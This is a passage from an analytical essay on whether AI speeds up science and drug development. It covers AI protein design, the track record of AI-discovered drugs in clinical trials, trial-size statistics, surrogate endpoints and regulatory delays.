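The survey relied on scientists' own estimates of their savings and recruited participants through online panels, which may attract heavy AI users. Neither weakness obviously explains why so many reported a growing backlog. If heavy users are overrepresented, other laboratories may develop similar backlogs as they use AI more.

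A second survey, which asked for forecasts instead, is much more optimistic. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI, reports that 98% of the scientists who responded expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of the scientists in the study had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 people answered, and they were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI. The scientists' actual use of ChatGPT is more informative than their forecasts. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, so most of the help went to desk work.

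### Protein design

Protein design shows that AI can greatly improve one step in developing a drug, though that step may be a small part of the whole process. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking or changing what it does. Scientists look for small proteins, called binders, that attach to a chosen target. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), designing binders from scratch has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

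OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that a general-purpose model can do much of this work. 羅 (2026) describes the experiment in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*. The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a binder should attach. The model wrote programs that designed suitable shapes. A specialised model then supplied the amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and other specialised models picked the best candidates. The company Onava made 322 of them, and 35, or 10.9%, showed signs of binding. Of those 35, 18 were for one target and only one was for another.

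That rate is not especially high. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares it with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 22–35% of Claude's designs bound to their targets, against 10–15% in a typical design project. The comparisons are rough because some targets are much harder than others. GPT-6.2 did better at changing existing proteins. When it redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to their target, 128 of 182 versions showed binding.

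At a hit rate of 11%, a laboratory has to make about nine designs to get one that binds, compared with about three at 35%. Laboratories can test hundreds of small proteins in a batch, so the higher rate saves little compared with the cost of a single trial in people. Even if AI cut the design step from three months to nothing, a twelve-year development process would be only about 2% shorter.

A protein that binds is also far from being a drug. 羅 notes that nobody has tested whether OpenAI's binders stick only to their targets, stay stable, have the intended effect on cells, or are safe and effective as treatments. The main benefit for now is that laboratories without a specialist can try more targets. This could raise throughput if some of the new targets are better, but otherwise it will mostly add to the backlog.

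### Better tools, but fewer drugs for the money

For decades, the drug industry's tools improved enormously, but they did not lead to more drugs for the money. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) counted the new drugs that American regulators approved for every billion dollars the industry spent on research and development. After adjusting for inflation, the number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an eightyfold fall in all. They called this Eroom's law, spelling backwards the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Meanwhile, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s.

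Scannell and colleagues proposed several causes. Regulators had become more cautious, and companies had tended to add staff and spending with little result. New drugs also had to improve on a growing number of good, cheap older ones. Their last explanation is the most relevant to AI. Companies had become very good at screening huge numbers of molecules against a target in the laboratory, but activity in the laboratory was a poor guide to whether a drug would work in people.

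In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley used a mathematical model of drug discovery to study how much it matters that a laboratory test's results match what later happens in patients. They measured the match as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Raising the correlation by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. AI could therefore make a large difference by predicting what will happen in patients, but using it to produce more candidates risks repeating the industry's earlier mistake.

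The decline has since stopped. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) found in *Breaking Eroom's Law* that the number of drugs per billion dollars had begun to rise again after about 2010. They partly credited better information, such as genetic evidence that a target plays a role in a disease. That fits the argument about prediction, though the industry's shift towards rare diseases, which often need smaller trials, also helped. Approval counts are a limited measure because they give a cure and a slight improvement on an old drug equal weight.

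Even outside medicine, research takes years to turn into inventions. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) traced citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million scientific papers. Where a patent cited a paper directly, the average gap between them was about seven years. Many papers were linked to a patent only through other papers that cited them, and those gaps were longer. Even with a patent, the owner may still have to develop, test and sell a product.

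AI could shorten this gap. For part of the seven years, nobody who could use the paper has noticed it, and AI systems can read far more papers than any inventor. If AI had connected the facts about CRISPR ten years sooner, gene editing might have started ten years sooner. The rest of the gap is spent on building and testing, where AI has helped less so far.

### Why storm forecasts reached the public before AlphaFold did

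AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, is probably the most celebrated scientific result of AI. Its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind released the method in 2021, and anyone can now look up more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, which makes them nearly a public good. In the essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, DeepMind researcher Kohli (2026) describes protein folding as one of science's "root node" bottlenecks, problems whose solution makes it possible to solve many others.

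Patients have felt little of this so far. A chemist can use a protein's structure to design a molecule that fits it, but can't tell from the structure whether blocking the protein will help against a disease or whether the molecule will damage the liver. Even among scientists, only a limited number need protein structures. Fengli Xu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sometimes asks audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their projects, and few people raise their hands, according to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. When Xu offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80% to 90% say yes.

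AI hurricane forecasts came into use much faster. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and it ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people about one more day of warning. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, it predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by as much as 30% at five days ahead, according to hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). The center was using AI models more than a year before DeepMind's paper on its model appeared in *Nature* in August 2026.

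The same company made both systems, so its skill can't explain the difference. Three features of the products can.

| AI result | How people find out whether it is right | Trials in people | Existing route to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecast | They wait a few days and see where the storm goes | None | Official forecasts and warnings |
| Predicted protein structure | A laboratory measures the real structure | Needed for any drug that comes from it | None until a drug exists |
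| Proof in pure mathematics | Mathematicians or a computer check each step | None | Usually none |

Checking is the most important of the three. Forecasters can test a model on each new storm and on decades of past ones. Laboratories can check AlphaFold's structures too, and have done so many times. But patients care whether a drug based on such a structure works, and nobody knows that until people have taken the drug, often for years.

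Forecasters could also test the AI models without putting anyone at risk, by running them alongside the older models and giving them more weight as they proved reliable. Doctors can't do the same with an untested drug. The public already received forecasts on television and warnings by phone, so people can benefit from the AI models without knowing they exist. They don't need to buy anything or get approval from an insurer or a doctor. If a materials scientist used AI to find a better battery chemistry, a company would have to build a factory before the public could benefit.

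AI systems have solved several well-known open problems in pure mathematics. Hall contrasts proofs, which people can check against formal rules, with predictions about what a protein does, which someone has to test in a living system. Although proofs are easier to check, a new one rarely changes daily life soon, because few products are held up for lack of a proof. Engineers who need a mathematical fact have often tested it on many examples and then relied on it for years without a proof. Other theorems become useful only when someone invents a technology that needs them. In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in whole-number division, and in 1977 three computer scientists used it in RSA, an encryption method that later protected online payments. Faster algorithms are the main exception, since programmers can put them straight into software that companies already use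 to schedule flights or plan deliveries.

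## How AI-designed drugs have fared in human trials

As of 5 December 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved any AI-discovered drug, not counting older drugs that AI matched to a new disease. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no approvals on 18 November, and the FDA's first decision on a candidate isn't due until March 2027. But companies have tested more than a hundred AI-discovered drugs in people, and the results give an early idea of what AI does well.

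### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

AI can help choose a drug's target (usually a protein), design a molecule that acts on it, and predict how the molecule will behave in the body, such as how quickly the liver will break it down and whether it will also act on other proteins. A company might use AI for all of these steps or only one.

No regulator has defined "AI-discovered", and the FDA's approval records don't show whether a company used AI, so counts vary depending on who makes them. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis, presented at a large cancer conference that year, which found that 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials. It also cites a tracker that put the number above 173. Companies seeking investors have good reason to use the label loosely. Even where AI contributed a lot, other work was needed.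 *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a review of the field, notes that every candidate it lists also required extensive chemistry and laboratory testing to reach trials.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of what AI can do in drug discovery, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that gradually scars the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years, and the approved drugs only slow the decline.

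*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug's target. Its target-finding software combined data on gene activity in patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers limited the search to certain kinds of protein that a small molecule could block and that were fairly new as targets, and a protein called TNIK ranked first. They had tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date to see whether it picked targets that drug companies took up later.

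Nobody had tried TNIK as a target for this disease, but biologists had already linked it to several of the processes that cause scarring. A second AI system then proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape was already known. The early versions stuck to TNIK well, but they dissolved poorly and liver samples broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them. Getting from target to finished candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the industry average at two and a half to four years.

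After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people raised no major safety concerns, Insilico ran a small, early Phase 2 trial (Phase 2a) with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, 17 of them took a placebo and three groups of 18 took rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. About half of the patients were also taking a standard drug. The researchers measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. The most encouraging result was in the 60 mg group, where this volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL. It fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

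The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 10.9 mL to a gain of 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group, and from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL for the placebo group. The difference between the groups is therefore about 119 mL, plus or minus roughly 130 mL, so the drug may have had no effect. Testing three doses also made it more likely that one would look good by chance, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. Side effects were mostly manageable, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

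The phase 3 trial of rentosertib should settle whether the drug works. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres are due to take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial's registry entry gives October 2029 for the main results, and one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the trial's start. Four years is more realistic, because three would fall a month before the results are due. If Insilico needs three months to apply and the regulator takes six to decide, the earliest approval would come around July 2030, probably in China.

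| Stage of rentosertib's development | Dates | Length | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | Began in 2020 or earlier | About 18 months | Yes, by one to two and a half years |
| Further laboratory and animal tests | Before the first human trial | About 12 months | No clear sign |
| Phase 1 | Before June 2023 | Not known | No clear sign |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months | No clear sign |
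| Gap before Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months | No |
| Phase 3 | September 2026 to October 2029 (expected) | 37 months | No clear sign |
| Application and review | To about July 2030 (estimate) | 9 months | Too early to know |

The 25-month gap between Phase 2a and Phase 3 was about as long as all the time AI saved. Insilico says human testing began 30 months after the project did, which means the project started by the end of 2020. Approval in mid-2030 would come at least nine and a half years later. Without AI, it might have taken ten and a half to twelve years, so AI would have shortened the wait by a tenth to a fifth.

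### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, will probably be the first drug described as AI-designed to get a decision from the FDA. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug maker Takeda bought it for $4 billion. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in the inflammation that causes psoriasis.

The evidence that zasocitinib works against psoriasis is strong. In two Phase 3 trials with about 1,800 people, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Between a quarter and a third had completely clear skin, and more than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit to week 60 (AJMC, 2026). Zasocitinib also did better than Otezla, an older psoriasis pill (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

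Takeda then tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu, a pill that blocks the same protein and has been on sale since 2022. *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) gives the results for 606 adults randomly assigned to one drug or the other. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of the zasocitinib group had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of the Sotyktu group. The FDA should decide on approval by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), and Europe's regulator is also reviewing the drug.

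If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. BioSpace already describes it as "designed with AI". Nimbus scientists assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both machine learning and physics-based simulation, which is much older than today's AI. Peter Tummino, the company's head of research, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound that Nimbus identified in 2020 (quoted by AIAIAI.FYI from the trade publication PharmaVoice).

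Zasocitinib is evidence that computers can help design a good molecule, but it doesn't show that AI can work out what to target, since drug companies already knew about TYK2. Zasocitinib and Sotyktu both block that protein, so the gap between them probably comes from the molecules themselves. A scientist interviewed in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* estimates that zasocitinib blocks about 91% of TYK2's activity over a day at the dose patients take, compared with 24% for Sotyktu. It is much harder to say how much of that improvement came from machine learning rather than physics or the chemists' skill.

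Development wasn't especially quick, either. Even with a known target and good results throughout, about seven years will have passed between the compound's discovery and the FDA's decision.

### Drugs that failed

DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was probably the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. The British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma said the early research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. They dropped the drug two years later, so patients did not benefit from the time saved. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says the drug had looked safe in Phase 1 and that companies often stop such projects for a mixture of medical and business reasons.

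Verge Genomics used its AI platform to find VRG50635, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In an early trial with patients, the drug missed its main efficacy goal. Verge had hoped the drug would lower blood levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein released by damaged nerve cells, but the levels rose. The company has since moved away from developing its own drugs and now looks for partners to use its platform.

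The failure of REC-994 is a reason for caution about rentosertib's promising early results. Recursion, an American company, developed REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of weak blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. In a Phase 2 trial, the affected areas shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on a placebo. Yet Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025, along with two others. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of such setbacks, attributes the failure to limited efficacy.

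Two other drugs failed for different reasons. BEN-2293, an eczema treatment from BenevolentAI, was safe in a trial of 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped work on its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the drug killed two patients in Phase 1.

Some companies have not yet tested a drug in people. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company set up to develop medicines using AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026. At the end of July 2026, the company had not named a drug candidate, according to IntuitionLabs.

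### Success rates

Individual drugs can't show whether AI improves the odds of success, because most drugs fail however companies find them. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure those odds. It looked at the records of companies built around AI and found a success rate of 80% to 90% in Phase 1. The table takes the underlying numbers from *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those numbers.

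| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Range that chance allows | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (about 88%) | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65%, or about 70% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | About 40%, or about 33% |

Each phase has two norms because sources disagree. The first comes from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, and the second from FDA figures in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026). With a Phase 1 norm of 50%, luck would almost never produce 21 or more successes out of 24, but with a norm of 70% it would do so about 4% of the time, which makes the result much less impressive, though still unusual.

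The usual explanation for the difference between the phases is that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, whereas Phase 2 also tests whether hitting the target helps patients. AI seems to be good at designing well-behaved molecules, but it has shown no sign yet of choosing targets better than people do. This fits Scannell's argument that the drug industry's main weakness is predicting what will work in patients.

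Even the good Phase 1 result may be partly due to easy targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Andreas Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI companies work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where nasty surprises are less likely. If other companies have already given people drugs that block a certain protein, a new drug that blocks it should have a better chance of passing Phase 1, whether or not AI designed it. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with an ordinary one for a similar target, but the published averages don't do this. The sample was also not random, and it's unclear how to count a drug like DSP-1181, which passed its safety test and then went no further.

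The newer count from the 2026 cancer conference covered 117 drugs, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. These figures are not success rates, because many of the other drugs were still in trials. The Phase 2 total is lower than the ten in the 2024 analysis, presumably because the two teams used different definitions.

Better molecules would still be valuable if the Phase 1 advantage is real. At the 2024 rates, 35 of every 100 drugs that start Phase 1 would get through Phase 2, about 50% more than the 23 at the FDA's rates, even though most of the improvement would not come from choosing better targets.

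It will take many more trials to find out whether AI also improves the odds of success in Phase 2. Distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from the usual 40% would take results from about 50 drugs, and distinguishing 50% from 40% would take about 190.

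## Why testing and approving a drug takes years

Even if everything goes well, rentosertib will spend about seven of its nine and a half years of development in human trials, in the gaps between them or under review. That would be quicker than the 2025 median of 10 years from first human trial to approval, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. The median was about a year shorter in 2024, at 8.9 years, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

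### Where the time goes

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average times for 2011 to 2020. Phase 1 took 2.3 years, Phase 2 took 3.6, Phase 3 took 3.3 and the regulatory process took 1.3. Within each phase, a trial goes through several steps:

- Start-up. An ethics board reviews the plan, and the sponsor signs a contract with each hospital. In an international trial of hip-fracture surgery, Dutch hospitals took a median of 41 days to start after ethics approval and Canadian hospitals took 232, according to *Central coordination as an alternative for local coordination*.
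- Recruitment. The median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026).
- Treatment. This can be one injection or years of daily pills.
- Waiting for outcomes. Psoriasis trials can measure clear skin after 16 weeks, but a trial that counts deaths from a slow cancer may need a decade.
- Analysis. Staff check the data, lock the database so that nobody can change it, and write up the results.

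After the last trial, the regulator reviews the application. For cancer drugs, this review took a median of six months, according to *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*. The 1.3-year average above probably also includes the time companies spend preparing their applications.

A small cancer trial in Lebanon and Jordan was expected to take about five years. Its plan, *Short-course radiation followed by mFOLFOX-6 plus avelumab for locally-advanced rectal adenocarcinoma*, allowed 18 months to recruit 44 patients, three years to treat and follow each patient, and seven months after the last visit to analyze the results and finish the report. Treatment would take only 16 weeks of the three years. If AI halved the first and last of these stages, the trial would take about four years.

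### Why a large effect needs fewer patients

Some patients get better and others get worse whatever they take, so a trial has to be large enough for the drug's effect to stand out from chance. Suppose a share *p*₁ of patients recover on a placebo and *p*₂ recover on the drug. Each group then needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

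If 30% of patients recover on the placebo and 70% on the drug, a trial needs 21 patients in each group, but it needs about 1,370 in each if only 35% recover on the drug. Halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula for trial size divides by the square of that difference. Hospitals that together recruit 100 patients a month would fill the first trial in two weeks and the second in more than two years.

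By this formula, Takeda could have shown that zasocitinib clears psoriasis better than a placebo with about eight patients in each group. Its two Phase 3 trials together had about 1,800 people. One reason they were so much larger is safety. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

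### Amodei and Teslo on what slows trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. He also blames bureaucracy for part of the delay. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, his example of a fast success, in nine months, but he argues that they should have done it in about two.

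In a later interview, Amodei suggested that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, a researcher who campaigns for cheaper and faster trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and AI may raise that share. But hospitals need just as long to recruit 1,000 patients whether or not the drug works.

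Amodei and Teslo differ partly because Amodei is discussing the size of a drug's effect, while Teslo is discussing how likely the drug is to work. A company could be almost certain that its drug prevents a few heart attacks and still need thousands of patients to prove it. If AI produces drugs with much larger effects, trials can be smaller and Amodei is right. If it mostly screens out drugs that would fail, the remaining drugs will need trials as large as today's.

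The COVID-19 vaccines are weaker evidence for Amodei's argument than they seem. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, but its main trial needed more than 43,000 volunteers because fewer than 1% of those given the placebo caught COVID-19 during the trial. The trial finished quickly because volunteers were plentiful and the virus was spreading fast. Governments had also ordered doses in advance, so companies could overlap trial phases and start production early.

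Janssen's single-dose vaccine prevented only about two-thirds of moderate to severe cases, but its clinical development was just as fast. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, an analysis of ten years of European registrations, found that both vaccines spent eight months in clinical development, compared with a median of 7.3 years for all the products it covered. The slowest, an antibiotic called oritavancin, took more than 18 years, partly because its maker had to change the manufacturing process several times.

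Teslo also distinguishes large Phase 3 trials, which mostly confirm that a drug works, from small early trials, from which researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. AI systems lack this early-trial data because developers train them mainly on results from cells and animals. Developers therefore need more early trials to improve these systems, and can do so only as fast as the trials produce results.

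In a reply to Teslo published by Asimov Press, a reader objects that Amodei has a far more capable AI in mind, one that could replace some trials with simulations or lab-grown organs. The reader adds that if every patient in a trial were perfectly healthy after a few months, nobody would insist on a 15-year study. This argument is good for diseases that people already have and can recover from, but weaker for preventive drugs, since a person who hasn't broken a hip looks the same whether or not the drug is working.

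### Osteoporosis

Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers can already predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, because removing a rat's ovaries makes it lose bone in much the same way as a woman after menopause. Osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time in Phase 3, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. Pharmaceutical Technology gives a lower benchmark of 67% for osteoporosis of all kinds, still above the average for all drugs.

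A high success rate has not been enough to attract heavy investment. Teslo counts only two drug candidates in late-stage development, even though more than ten million Americans have the disease and a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so Phase 3 trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

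Suppose 2% of women on a placebo break a hip within three years, and a drug cuts this by 30%, to 1.4%. By the formula, a trial would need about 14,600 women to detect the difference. If the drug cut hip fractures by 80%, about 1,450 would be enough. Amodei is right that a much stronger drug would make the trial far smaller and cheaper. But the company would still have to follow the women for three years, unless it recruited several times as many and counted their fractures over a shorter period.

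Better prediction of which trials will succeed would help much less. If a trial costs $750 million and 83.7% of trials succeed, each success costs about $900 million. An AI system that predicted this perfectly would cut that to $750 million, a saving of 16%.

Trial costs may not be the only reason for the lack of investment. *Proxy Praxis*, a series by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive drug treatment. It also reports that few have taken up romosozumab, approved in 2019, because of its price, injections and warnings about heart risks. A company could reasonably doubt that a new drug would sell. Existing drugs also make trials harder. If women in the comparison group take a drug that already prevents some fractures, a new drug can prevent fewer additional ones.

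### How trial length steers research money

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a drug for cancer that had spread. It followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer confined to the prostate. It followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in all. A company paid for the first trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

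Osteoporosis is somewhere between these two. The table shows where each argument fits best.

| Condition | What the trial measures | Typical wait for each patient | Would a much stronger drug shorten the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | Clear skin | 16 weeks | Yes, apart from safety checks |
| Prostate cancer that has spread | Survival | About one year | Yes |
| Osteoporosis | Fractures | Three to five years | Partly, since it needs far fewer patients |
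| Early prostate cancer | Survival | About nine years | Only a little |
| Ageing | Survival or years of good health | Decades | Hardly at all, without a reliable early marker |

Long trials also discourage companies from developing some drugs. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file when they discover a compound. A drug that takes eight years to reach the market has 12 years of protection left, while one that needs an 18-year trial has two at most. Managers who care mostly about the next few years have another reason to avoid slow projects.

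Budish and colleagues counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 trials enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

There might be fewer good ideas for drugs to treat early cancers, so the researchers ran two checks. For cancers where regulators accept quicker measures than survival, the researchers found no shortage of research on patients who live longer. They also found that private funding falls more steeply than public funding as survival times rise. Together these findings are fairly strong evidence that the length of trials itself discourages investment, though they can't separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers.

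By one estimate, American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because drugs take so long to develop. The figure is rough because it assumes that the research discouraged by long development times would have produced useful treatments. If AI improves drug candidates without shortening trials, companies will probably develop most of them for the diseases that already attract the most money.

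### Surrogate endpoints

The most direct way to shorten a trial's wait for outcomes is to use a surrogate endpoint, a measurable marker that replaces the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Shorter trials can also attract more investment. According to Institute for Progress, the FDA relies on surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and Budish and colleagues found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. They estimated that each year cut from development raises investment by 7% to 23%.

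The FDA (2025) announced on 19 December that Phase 3 osteoporosis trials in women after menopause may also use a surrogate, the change in hip bone density after 24 months, instead of counting fractures. Institute for Progress cites estimates that such trials would need 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million. It also expects them to take less than 18 months, but a 24-month measurement can't be done in that time. The new rule will cut companies' trial costs by at least four-fifths but perhaps save only one to three years.

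Getting the FDA to accept bone density as a surrogate endpoint took 12 years, although doctors had used the measure for decades and the work required no new experiments. A small group of academics had to gather data on more than 150,000 participants from 50 old trials. Companies had merged or sold the rights to many of the datasets, so the group spent years finding the owners and negotiating with their lawyers. It had about $2 million in total. Any company can use a surrogate once it has been validated, so each had an incentive to let others pay for the work. AI could have sped up the analysis, but not much of the negotiation.

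### When the marker improves and the patient does not

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they widely prescribed drugs that suppress such beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its organisers first confirmed that the drugs suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned about 1,500 patients to keep taking encainide or flecainide or to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. This means the drugs killed about one in every 20 patients who took them, even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

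A marker can accompany a disease without causing its harm, or a drug can do damage that the marker doesn't show. For example, fluoride raised bone density in people with osteoporosis but didn't reduce fractures, because it changed the chemistry of the bone and made it more brittle. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib did prevent fractures, in a programme with more than 16,000 women, but a later analysis found that it also raised the risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it. A trial of 1,000 women might not have revealed this. If the drug raised the share who had a stroke from 1% to 1.5%, we would expect five strokes among 500 women not taking it and seven or eight among 500 taking it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

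Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows the risk of approving a drug based on a doubtful marker. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although several large trials of other drugs had shown that clearing amyloid didn't reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's outside advisers resigned. The drug cost $56,000 a year, Medicare restricted coverage, and the maker later took it off the market. Amyloid may have some value as a marker, since lecanemab, a later drug that clears it, slowed decline slightly, but nobody could have known that from the evidence available in 2021.

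Many markers now in use have had little checking. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a pooled analysis of whether drugs that improve the marker also help patients. Of the other 15, only three showed a consistently strong link. A marker can also be reliable in one disease and not in another. The time before a tumour grows predicts survival well in advanced bowel cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on this marker and later withdrew the approval.

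Surrogates are still useful for slow diseases, because without them there may be no drug at all. The evidence for bone density is unusually good, and a company that uses it could still track fractures and strokes in its patients after approval. But in cancer, drugs approved on a surrogate usually stay on the market even when later trials find no gain in survival.

### Starting trials sooner

In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Trials in the United States need both an ethics review and the FDA's permission. Teslo, who wants the United States to copy the Australian system for most simple drugs, says, based on informal interviews, that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical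 Development* (2026) says that Phase 1 trials take nine months in China and up to two years in the United States.

The FDA has tried to speed up its own process. In June 2026 it clarified which manufacturing data companies need for a first human trial. It says they can save 6 to 12 months by collecting only those data (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026). In September it launched a pilot that pairs companies with research institutions to prepare their applications (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026).

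Saving a year would shorten a ten-year process by a tenth. The gain could be larger for what Teslo calls learning trials, because a team that tests and redesigns a treatment over three rounds would save that time in each round.

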